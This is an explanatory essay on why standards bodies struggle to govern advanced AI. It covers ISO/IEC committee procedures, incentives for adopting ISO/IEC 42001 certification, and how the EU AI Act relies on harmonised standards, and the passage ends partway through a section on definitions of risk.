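# Why standards bodies struggle to govern advanced AI

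## What are standards bodies, and how do they make a standard?

A technical standard is a document that gives people a common way to make, test or manage something. There are standards for the dimensions of shipping containers, the protocol laptops use to join Wi-Fi networks, and the way companies track their effect on the environment. Committees within standards development organisations (SDOs, or standards bodies) write these documents, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires people to follow them. Since the late 2010s, several of the largest standards bodies have been writing standards for artificial intelligence. Governments and companies hope these standards will make advanced AI safer and keep different countries' rules compatible. "Advanced AI" covers general-purpose systems such as large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, and the agents that developers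 build on them. "Frontier AI" means the most capable of these systems at a given time.

ISO and IEC, the two standards bodies that matter most for AI, define a standard in their Guide 2 as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Its aim is "the optimum degree of order in a given context". In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, the Oxford researchers Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi (2025) use this definition rather than a wider one from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, which would include the rules of business consortia and open-source communities. Under the ISO definition, much of the practical guidance on testing frontier models doesn't count as a standard, because it comes from consortia and government institutes.

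### The main bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental organisation in Geneva that dates from 1947 and has members in more than 170 countries. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also in Geneva, covers electrical and electronic technology. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency, and its AI standards mostly concern the use of AI in networks. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose standards arm produced the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC.

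In 1987, ISO and IEC combined their work on computing in a joint committee, JTC 1, which has written thousands of standards, including one for the JPEG image format. Its AI subcommittee, SC 42, first met in April 2018, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) supplies its chair and committee manager, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). SC 42 has grown quickly. An archived ISO page shows that it had six published standards and 31 participating countries in December 2020. By 2025, Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating and 25 observing countries.

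The European committee is JTC 21, which belongs jointly to CEN and CENELEC. It writes the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act, and a company that follows them will be legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Many of its documents derive from ISO/IEC ones, and SC 42 and JTC 21 can develop standards together under the Vienna Agreement, a cooperation pact between international and European standards bodies.

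Outside organisations can take part in SC 42 as liaisons. ISO's list includes the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and MLCommons (an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks). These liaisons can attend meetings, comment on drafts and propose new projects, but they cannot vote.

### From proposal to publication

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards organisations, called national bodies, such as ANSI for the United States and BSI for the United Kingdom. In a joint committee like SC 42, each country has one vote, regardless of its size or how many experts it sends. Participating members (P-members) have to vote and contribute to meetings, while observing members (O-members) may attend and comment. Companies cannot vote, but their employees can serve as experts and help their national body decide its position.

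The rulebook is the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced an older edition that had separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1.

In April 2022, for example, SC 42 agreed to ask its members whether they wanted a standard on AI system impact assessment, which is how an organisation works out what its AI system may do to people and society. That project became ISO/IEC 42005. A similar project starting today would go as follows.

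If the technology is too immature for target dates, the committee can first register the subject as a preliminary work item. SC 42 has one on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to the speaker biography in Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). Otherwise the work begins with a formal proposal, which might come from a national body, another committee or a liaison organisation. The proposer supplies a first draft, or at least an outline, and nominates a project leader. Then the P-members vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, the project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least five of the approving countries commit experts to the work.

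Those experts form a working group and write the working draft. National bodies appoint them, but they act in a personal capacity and not as delegates of their countries. Once the group agrees on a text, it goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. This is the main chance for national bodies to change the content. The committee has to respond to every comment, and it may circulate one revised draft after another until the chair judges that there is consensus. (The chair can also skip this stage if the experts already agree.)

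ISO/IEC use "consensus" in a weaker sense than the everyday one. They define it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", following a process that tries to take everyone's views into account. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide, case by case, whose interests are concerned and whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail they may record the objection and carry on. Objectors can appeal, but a single company or country cannot block an AI standard by holding out. It can probably slow one down, because the committee must respond to every comment.

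The draft then leaves the committee and goes, as an enquiry draft, to every national body in ISO and IEC, including those that took no part in writing it. From this stage on, it advances by vote rather than by the chair's judgement. To pass, it needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

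When only P-members vote, the second bar is the higher one. Suppose 40 of them vote, 28 for and 12 against. The 70% in favour clears the first bar, but the 30% against is too high for the second, so the draft fails. If ten countries outside the committee also vote yes, the votes against fall to 12 out of 50, or 24%, and the draft passes. Countries that took no part in the drafting can therefore decide whether a draft passes.

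A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the working group makes technical changes in response to comments, the text normally returns to all the national bodies as a final draft for a yes-or-no vote under the same two conditions. Nobody can alter the technical content at that point. A final draft that fails goes back to the committee, which can rework it, cancel it or publish it as a lesser document. A project that has not reached this last stage within 36 months lapses unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year.

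After a standard is published, the committee responsible for it reviews it periodically. ISO (2026) told its members that "stability dates" will replace scheduled reviews from May 2027. A stability date is the year until which the committee expects a document to stay unchanged. For a first edition, it can be at most five years away. The committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document before that date.

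ISO and IEC also publish Technical Specifications (TS) for subjects still under development. A TS skips the enquiry draft and needs only a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting. People who write about AI governance also use "technical specification" more loosely, for any document more detailed than a standard, such as one that sets exact tests for a model. This looser meaning is the usual one in arguments about who should write the rules for frontier AI.

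### Kinds of standard, and the ones for AI

Companies have a reason to cooperate on some of the problems that standards solve, but not on others. A rail gauge is an interconnection standard. Two railways with different gauges cannot share trains, so each gains by matching the other, and once they match, neither has a reason to change. A pollution limit is an externality standard, which is meant to reduce the harm that one party does to others. A factory that filters its smoke pays for the filter while its neighbours get the clean air, so each factory does best if all the others comply and it does not. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) applies game theory to both kinds of standard. It treats interconnection as a coordination game, in which a standard more or less enforces itself, and an externality as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the standard needs outside help from auditors, regulators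 or demanding customers.

AI mostly resembles the pollution case. Roberts and Ziosi found comparatively little demand for interconnection standards, because one company's language model doesn't need to be compatible with another's to work. Most of the effort has gone into making AI safer and more ethical, and into a related problem they call policy externalities, where one country's law burdens companies in another. A common international standard can spare those companies from meeting several sets of rules.

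The other distinction concerns what the standard applies to. A performance standard, which Cihon calls a product standard, sets what a thing must be or do. Anyone with a tape measure can check a shipping container. A process standard sets how an organisation works. ISO 9001, the best-known example, covers quality management, and a company can follow it and still turn out a mediocre product, only consistently. Cihon gives examples of all four combinations:

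| | Product | Process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Interconnection** | Wi-Fi protocol (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| **Externality** | Paper from sustainable sources (Forest Stewardship Council) | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

The main AI standards from SC 42 are these:

- ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines AI terms, bias and fairness among them. SC 42 has been updating it for advanced AI.
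- ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing the risks of AI.
- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work, and auditors can certify an organisation against it.
- ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on AI system impact assessment.
- ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) describes ways to treat unwanted bias in machine-learning systems that sort cases into groups or predict a number.

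None of the five sets a level of safety that a model has to reach, so a company could in principle follow all of them and still release a model that does badly on safety tests. SC 42 is drafting a more specific document, numbered 42119-8, on benchmarking language models and on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.

### Why people hoped standards could govern AI

Cihon made an early and detailed case for standards in 2019, as a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Cihon argues that governments competing for an AI industry may offer incentives and relax oversight. If enough of them do, the result is a race to the bottom that no country can stop alone, so minimum requirements have to be set internationally. For this, Cihon looks to existing bodies rather than designing a new treaty organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency.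 ISO, IEC and IEEE already bring experts together and have long practice in settling technical disagreements.

Regulators also cite the standards these bodies publish, governments require them in procurement, large companies write them into contracts with suppliers, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade pushes member states to base their regulations on them. Roberts and Ziosi give this agreement less weight, because it has broad exceptions and countries diverge in practice. Cihon also expected standards to build trust. A lab that publicly commits to a standard reveals something about how it works without publishing its research, which might make rival labs and states a little less afraid of each other.

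The evidence came from other fields. By 2017 organisations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, even though certifying one facility could cost more than $100,000. These numbers show that companies will sometimes pay a lot to follow a voluntary externality standard. They are much weaker evidence that the standards work, because a count of certificates does not measure pollution or security breaches. Cihon also concedes that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems.

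Cihon also saw where the approach might fail. The further an activity is from an ordinary market transaction, the less reason people have to demand a standard for it, and safety practice in a lab's basic research is very far from one. Cihon thought a standard for such practice was unlikely to appear "without concerted effort from the AI community". Yet in 2019, the leading AI labs that worried most about these risks were absent from the committees.

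The hope spread anyway, and five years later *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reported that standards were widely seen as a precondition for developing and deploying frontier AI safely.

### What people inside the system think

Little public data exists to test that hope. Many standards bodies do not publish who proposed or drafted a standard, and no public dataset records which companies follow which standards. For a working paper dated May 2025, Roberts and Ziosi therefore held 50 semi-structured interviews with AI standards experts, asking about the existing standards, how well these apply to advanced AI, and whether standards bodies are the right institutions to fill the gaps. To get a range of views, they chose people who write standards in the traditional bodies, people in rival institutions such as business consortia, and people in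 government and industry who have to use the standards. The last two groups were included to balance the views of the standards writers, who have a stake in the answer. One interviewee remarked that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

The interviews centred on one case, fairness in language models. Fairness is contentious, though researchers have studied it for years, and language models make it harder to test. With software that screens job applicants, a tester can compare the share of men and women it recommends. A language model writes text for many purposes, so there is no single ratio to check.

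The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could play some role. They credited the traditional bodies with a strong reputation among governments and industry, robust procedures, broad international representation and a record of standards that had made a difference. They also described four obstacles. Companies have weak reasons to adopt AI standards. Drafting them takes so much time and money that small firms, civil society groups and poorer countries are largely absent. Fairness involves value judgments that technical committees have little practice in making. Finally, the procedures are slow for a technology that is complex and changes quickly.

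From this, Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should write higher-level standards, mainly for processes and management, on "trailing-edge" problems that people already understand fairly well, rather than try to standardise the frontier. For detailed specifications, they should work with consortia and AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI), which can produce them faster. This is the two researchers' own argument, based on the interviews and earlier scholarship, not a position that the 50 experts endorsed.

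The study is the best available evidence on how these committees cope with advanced AI, but it has limits. Its purposive sampling shows the range of views better than how common each one is, and the paper mostly reports that "many" or "some" participants held an opinion. Roberts and Ziosi say the single case is not meant to represent all of AI governance. Fairness is unusually value-laden, so the third obstacle is probably greater here than it would be for, say, protecting a model's weights from theft. Fairness is also a relatively mature subject, which suggests that the problem of speed could be worse for newer risks.

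The interviews also predate the current generation of models and agents, and the October 2026 rules, which abolished the separate 18-, 24- and 36-month development tracks that the paper describes. Later reports that seem to confirm the findings may only be repeating them. For example, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) states as fact that Big Tech staff work up to 80 hours a week on standards, but in Roberts and Ziosi's paper that figure is a remark by one interviewee.

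## Why would an AI company follow a voluntary standard?

A safety standard for AI has the same weakness as a pollution limit because each company would rather have its rivals comply than comply itself. An example with two companies shows how large a reward a company would need in order to comply.

### Adoption as a game

Suppose a safety measure costs 3 to the company that adopts it. Each adoption also brings a benefit of 2 to both companies, perhaps because an accident at either one would lead to public anger and stricter laws for both. (The numbers are only illustrative.) One company's result then depends on its own choice and on the other's:

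| | The other company adopts | The other company stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **This company adopts** | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| **This company stays out** | 2 | 0 |

If the other company adopts the measure, this company gets 1 by adopting and 2 by staying out. If the other stays out, this company gets −1 by adopting and 0 by staying out. Staying out is better by 1 in both cases. The other company faces the same choice, so neither adopts and both get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had adopted. Cihon saw this prisoner's dilemma in externality standards. A mutual promise to adopt doesn't solve it, because either company can gain 1 by breaking the promise.

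An adopter gives up 3 and gets back only 2 of the 4 that its measure is worth to the pair, so it loses 1. A private reward of more than 1, which only adopters receive, makes adopting worthwhile. Suppose the reward is 1.5. If the other company adopts, a company gets 2.5 by adopting and 2 by staying out. If the other doesn't, it gets 0.5 by adopting and 0 by staying out. Both companies now adopt, whatever they expect of each other. A penalty of 1.5 for staying out would have the same effect, but a reward of 0.8 would be too small to change either company's choice.

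The reward needed depends on who benefits from the measure. If a safer model mostly protects people outside the industry, the adopter gets back less than 2. If the adopter gets back nothing, the reward has to exceed 3.

The reward also has to depend on adopting the measure. Suppose a company could earn the same 1.5 by spending 0.5 on paperwork and skipping the measure. It would end up 1 better off than if it had done nothing, while a company that adopted the measure would be only 0.5 better off. Companies would then choose the paperwork, and the standard would spread without making anyone safer.

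Once two railways agree on a gauge, a standards body doesn't need to reward or inspect them to make them use it. Suppose each earns 2 if their gauges match and 0 if they don't. Either railway then gains 2 by matching the other, so it will convert its track as long as the work costs less than 2. They may well argue over whose gauge to use, since one of them has to pay for the conversion, and a standards body can help settle that argument.

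Besides legal backing, Roberts and Ziosi look to commerce and reputation for the extra incentives that safety standards need. Both work only if someone outside the company can tell that it has adopted the standard and cares enough to reward it.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies usually show that they follow a standard by getting certified. An outside auditor examines the organisation and confirms in writing that it meets the standard, so each customer doesn't have to investigate for itself. The main AI standard that companies certify against is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems.

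Its requirements follow the template that ISO uses for quality management and information security. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes clauses 4 to 10 as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. An organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover and identifies its role in them, such as AI provider or customer. It assesses the risks, and where an AI system could seriously affect people or society, it also carries out an impact assessment. An annex lists controls it can use to treat the risks. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making LLM applications accountable, groups these controls under policy, roles, impact assessment, life cycle, data, transparency and third-party relationships.

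Under 42001, a company that sells software for screening job applicants would have to put somebody in charge, consider how the software might treat applicants unfairly, decide what to do about it, keep records and check later whether the remedy worked. The standard sets no numerical limit on unfairness. As *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* explains, how much is too much is determined by the context, a contract or the law.

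Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits, and national accreditation bodies check that the certifiers are competent. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out "additional requirements" for bodies that audit AI management systems (ISO, 2025), came out only in July 2025, more than a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001. By then, auditors working under the general rules for management systems had already certified several large companies.

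A 42001 certificate is a modest document. The one held by Auditdata (2026), a company in Copenhagen, runs from 9 April 2026 to 8 April 2029, with the first surveillance audit due within a year. It covers the use of AI to support software development, and in consulting and internal work, but "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". So Auditdata can tell customers that it manages its use of AI in line with the standard, but it can't put a 42001 mark on its software.

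The same limit applies to a company that builds frontier models. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a management-system certificate shows that an organisation has a documented, audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts 42001 with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which assessors use to examine a single system through a long questionnaire about its technical characteristics and how it behaves in operation.

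The experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that language models change constantly, so a certificate for a model might lose its value soon after the auditor signs it. Some of them thought it would be better to certify the organisation. A developer could then replace its model several times between two annual audits and keep a valid certificate, but only because the certificate doesn't cover the model itself, which is what people worry about. It does give some assurance that the company has a procedure for assessing each new version.

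In terms of the game, a company earns the reward under ISO/IEC 42001 by following a procedure. That may be good enough if a careful procedure reliably leads to safer models. But a company that can satisfy the auditor and then overrule its own risk assessment when a launch is at stake is closer to the company that earned the reward with paperwork.

### Who would reward the certificate

Companies have followed some voluntary standards mainly because **large customers** insisted on them. A supermarket chain that buys a large share of a factory's output can demand an environmental certificate, and the factory will get one rather than lose the contract. The legal scholar Michael Vandenbergh named this the "New Walmart Effect", and Roberts and Ziosi use it to explain why the pressure on AI developers is weaker. A general-purpose model has customers in nearly every sector. A hospital, a bank and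 a games studio may all use the same model, but none of them accounts for much of the developer's income, and they want different safeguards. Only a few developers make the most capable models, so a customer that threatens to leave also has few alternatives.

Customers have more power over smaller companies that sell AI products to businesses. Corporate buyers often spend months reviewing the risks of new software. LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from the Malaysian technology company Aventra, claims that the company's 42001 certificate lets buyers skip these reviews entirely. This is advertising, and a careful buyer would still want to test the product, since the certificate doesn't cover it. But even a shorter review could be worth a lot to a company that sells to many large businesses.

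**Public procurement** partly avoids the problem of scattered customers, because a government can set one rule for all its agencies. At least one frontier developer has already met such a rule, evidently because it considered the federal market worth the effort. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists a separate version of ChatGPT Enterprise and a government access point for its models, both of which comply with FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. But FedRAMP covers the security of the service rather than how the model behaves, and OpenAI met it by making a special version for the government. A procurement rule on AI safety might have an equally narrow effect unless it applied to how the company trains and tests the model that all its customers share.

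**Liability** could reward adoption if courts treated a standard as a measure of reasonable care. A developer facing a lawsuit could then cite its certificate, while one that had ignored the standard would have to explain why. The protection would be partial at best, because a court can find even common practice inadequate. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for losses in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although radios were not yet general practice in the trade. A standard as general as 42001 gives a developer even less protection, because a claimant can accept that the company had a sound procedure and still argue that it tested the model in question badly. The risk assessments that the standard requires might even help the claimant, if they show that the company knew about the danger.

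Somebody also has to sue and win. A person harmed by an AI product may not know which company's model it uses, or whether the model's developer or the business that built the product is at fault. If a disaster were large enough to bankrupt the developer, damages beyond that point would not influence its decisions.

**Insurers** could include these risks in yearly premiums and charge certified companies less. They can offer discounts for smoke alarms because they have long records of fires in houses with and without them. For AI, they would need to know that certified companies cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones, and 42001 is too new to have produced much of a record. Insurers also dislike the risk that a flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of customers at once, because all the claims would arrive together. They might respond by excluding or capping coverage rather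 than offering a discount, and then the developer's premium would barely reflect the risk of the worst outcomes.

**Reputation** is the reward that developers mention most openly. When announcing its certificate, Anthropic (2025) said it hoped to reassure its partners and the public of its commitment to AI safety. Partners may well take notice, because large businesses have compliance staff who know what an ISO certificate is, though most chatbot users probably don't. The certificate also stops setting a company apart once its main rivals have it. After that, it mostly penalizes companies without one, which is still an incentive to adopt the standard but gives nobody a reason to do more than the minimum.

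### Who has adopted it

The experts in the 2025 interviews were pessimistic. They said that companies were starting to use some international AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, but that overall adoption was low. They attributed this to weak incentives and to companies having too many documents to choose from. Industry consortia and government institutes publish guidance, benchmarks and technical reports that overlap with the formal standards and often serve the same purpose. Some of these complement one another, but participants described a general sense of being overwhelmed.

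Overlapping standards waste compliance officers' time and weaken the incentive to follow any one of them. A certificate is worth most when every customer accepts the same one. If one customer asks for ISO/IEC 42001, another for a consortium's benchmark and a third for its own questionnaire, a company gains less from following any one document, possibly less than it spends on compliance. A company can also pick the least demanding document and truthfully report that it follows recognised guidance. The industry would therefore gain from settling on one document, but this would solve only the smaller part of the problem, because companies would still need a push to comply.

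Since those interviews, more large developers have adopted 42001 than the pessimistic view would suggest. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank focused on relations between Europe and the United States, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified, and calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". The list doesn't include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, though Bologa does not present it as complete.

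These certificates differ a good deal in what they cover:

- The cloud provider AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A year later it passed its first surveillance audit with no findings.
- Anthropic's dates from January 2025. It covers the company's AI management system, and the certifier was Schellman, which has accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board.
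- Microsoft (2025) describes a certificate for two products, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat, from the certification body Mastermind.
- OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page describes the broadest scope, which takes in its consumer and business products and its models. The page displays a certification badge but gives neither the certifier nor the date.

The headline "Microsoft has 42001 certification" can refer to two office products, so a buyer has to read each certificate's scope to learn what the auditor examined.

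Outside this group, the numbers are small and uncertain. NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) repeats an industry estimate that about 350 organisations worldwide had a certificate by mid-2026. NovelVista sells training courses on the standard. Aventra put the figure at fewer than 400 in an October press release advertising its own certificate. Neither company explains how the organisations were counted, and both figures may come from the same source.

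Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement from the international association of accreditation bodies, reports that ISO's yearly survey of certificates has included 42001 for the first time, which will provide better numbers than the unofficial estimates. The survey counts certificates that were valid at the end of 2025 and came from certifiers with recognised accreditation. It found 1,611,729 for ISO 9001, the quality standard, and 739,390 for ISO 14001, the environmental one. If the unofficial estimates for 42001 are roughly right, there are about 2,000 environmental certificates for every organisation with an AI certificate. The comparison is a little unfair, since ISO 14001 dates from 1996 and applies to almost any business, while accredited certification for 42001 began only in 2024 and 2025, as *LAAF* points out.

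Even an exact count of certificates wouldn't show how widely companies follow a standard. Some follow it without paying for an audit, and others certify one product and ignore the standard everywhere else. Without public data on adoption, outsiders can't easily tell these companies apart. For frontier AI, which companies are certified also matters more than how many. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a few hundred certificates could include all of them or none.

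The early uptake is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that AI companies have no reason to adopt an externality standard until a law forces them. Several of the most important developers got certificates without any such law. But 42001 requires comparatively little of them. Many already had a certificate for information security, which follows the same template, so part of the work was done. The standard also doesn't require a developer to delay a launch or withhold a model because of a test result. In the game, the cost of adoption may have been nearer to 0.5 than to 3, and a modest reward from business customers was enough to cover it. OpenAI lists its 42001 certificate next to its data security and payment credentials, which suggests that the certificate is meant for those customers. Early uptake doesn't show that they would also reward a developer for adopting a standard that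 delayed its launches by several months.

### Did the older standards change what companies did?

Certificates for environmental and quality management have existed for decades, so researchers have been able to study whether certification changes how companies behave. The main difficulty is that companies choose whether to get certified. If certified factories pollute less, it may be because clean factories find it easier to get a certificate.

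In their 2005 article *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,700 industrial facilities in the United States and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government environmental regulations. Their statistical model also estimated which facilities were likely to join, to separate the standard's effect from differences between the facilities that join and those that don't. They argue that the standard had a good reputation with outsiders and that facilities took costly steps to share in it, which is close to the private reward in the game.

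*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 article by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, found the opposite in the chemical industry. It examined Responsible Care, a programme that the American industry's trade association ran for its members. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme had no explicit sanctions for members who failed to comply, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without them. ISO 14001's outside audits may explain the difference between the two results, although the studies also measured different things in different sets of companies.

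David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not. Their 2010 article, *Quality Management and Job Quality*, reports that adopters were much more likely to survive, and that those that did had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Adopting the standard seems to have been good for business. There were only weak signs that it made workers safer, though ISO 9001 isn't meant to do that.

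Companies might grow faster after certification because they are better managed or because customers trust the certificate. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King tried to separate these explanations in a 2006 article, *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, using eleven years of data on American manufacturing plants. Plants grew faster after certification, and improvements in their operations did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble finding out about their suppliers. Both findings are consistent with the certificate working mainly as a signal to buyers.

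Buyers of advanced AI have great difficulty learning about their suppliers, so on this evidence a 42001 certificate could be valuable to a developer whether or not it changes how the developer works. The ISO 14001 result is more encouraging, but it depended on conditions that AI mostly lacks. American factories were already subject to environmental laws, and regulators kept records of who broke them, so the factories had definite rules to follow and researchers could measure compliance.

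A similar study of 42001 would have to compare safety incidents or test results at certified companies with those at similar uncertified ones, before and after the audit. There are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison, and most of the well-known ones already have certificates. The comparison might be possible among the smaller companies that build products on their models, if researchers could find out which are certified and what has gone wrong at each.

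## What changes when a law relies on standards?

Customers, insurers and courts give AI companies only modest reasons to follow a safety standard, but a law can add a stronger one. The EU's AI Act imposes fines when "high-risk" AI systems fall short of its requirements, and it lets companies use European standards to show that their systems comply. High-risk systems include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

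The Act doesn't make the standards compulsory. A provider (a company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name) must meet the legal requirements, but may do so in any way it can defend. For most breaches, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product legislation has set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. In the earlier example, Article 15 of the AI Act requires the company's software for screening job applicants to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but gives no figure or test.

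The European Commission therefore asked CEN and CENELEC for standards. It made its first request in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it two years later. The replacement, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system complies). Together, the standards must cover Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act.

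The standards must require providers to choose suitable measures of accuracy, declare them and check that they work. The request defines accuracy as how well a system does the task it was designed for, which is broader than statistical accuracy. Screening software that matched an employer's past hiring decisions 95% of the time would be statistically accurate, but if those decisions were poor, it would still be bad at finding qualified people.

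JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Seven Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and advisers. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they don't write the text. Each standard must include an Annex Z, which matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements the standard leaves out.

The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the request. It used to rely on outside consultants for such reviews, but for AI it is using its own staff. They had some practice in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission can refuse to endorse a standard, but it told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with the technical content of one that meets the legal objectives.

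If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. This citation gives the standard its legal effect. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to reach this stage. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable on 14 October 2026.

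Once the Commission has cited a standard, the law presumes that a system conforming to it meets the requirements the standard covers. This **presumption of conformity** moves the burden of proof to public authorities, according to the European Commission's guidance on the standards. An authority that doubted the accuracy of the screening software would have to show that the software broke the law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* limits the presumption to what the standard covers, so following a standard on accuracy would not show that the company had trained its software on suitable data.

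### What a company gains by following the standard

A company that ignores the standard has to make its own case that it complies with the law. The screening company would need to explain why it chose its measure of accuracy, why its test applicants resemble real ones and why the result is good enough. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof, and assessors would have trouble comparing different companies' evidence.

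Making compliance cheaper to prove can determine whether a company complies. In the two-company game, adopting a safety measure left a company 1 worse off than staying out. Suppose a law imposes a fine of 15 and the authorities catch one offender in ten, so staying out costs 1.5 on average. If the company can prove compliance by following a standard, at a cost of 0.3, complying costs 1.3 in total and the company complies. If it has to build its own case for 0.8, the total is 1.8, and it does better to risk the fine. Enforcement still matters more than the standard, because if the authorities caught only one offender in twenty, the average fine would be 0.75 and the company would not comply even if proof were free.

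The presumption also makes a weak standard more harmful. If the screening company could follow the standard and still sell unfair software, it would have legal protection as well as a certificate to show customers. An authority could overcome the presumption, but it would first have to find and prove the unfairness.

Following standards also gives some companies a simpler procedure. A provider of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess its own compliance only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a government. A provider of recruitment software may assess its own compliance in either case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, has a similar rule for regulated products. Where product law lets a manufacturer avoid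 an outside assessment by following standards, it can do so only if the standards it has applied also cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The first citation doesn't fit neatly with the wording of the Act. Article 40 grants a presumption of conformity for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but EN 18286 supports the quality management duty in Article 17, which is in Section 3. BSI, the UK's national standards body, nonetheless advertises the presumption in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). The July amendment also refers to a presumption for both sections when it instructs the Commission to request further standards. Lawmakers evidently meant the presumption to cover quality management, but a company in a dispute would probably want clearer wording.

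Nobody yet knows how much the presumption changes what companies do. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the standards were late. A company that follows EN 18286 before its deadline is preparing for a duty that doesn't yet apply.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, and several large developers were certified to it. The European Commission's request let JTC 21 reuse ISO and IEC texts only if they were compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations, and with EU values. The Commission considers that ISO/IEC 42001 can help a company set up an AI management system, but that its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

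ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act define "risk" differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", a phrase from ISO's common template for management systems. The effect can be good or bad, and an organisation considers it in relation to its own objectives. In the Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Suppose the screening software handles 100,000 applicants a year and wrongly rejects 2,000 of them because of gaps in their work history. Most of those rejected are women returning from maternity leave, and few learn why they didn't get an interview. The company expects complaints and lost contracts to cost it €50,000 a year. Repairing the software would cost €400,000 and delay a version that customers are waiting for. Judged by the company's own objectives, the risk might be worth accepting.

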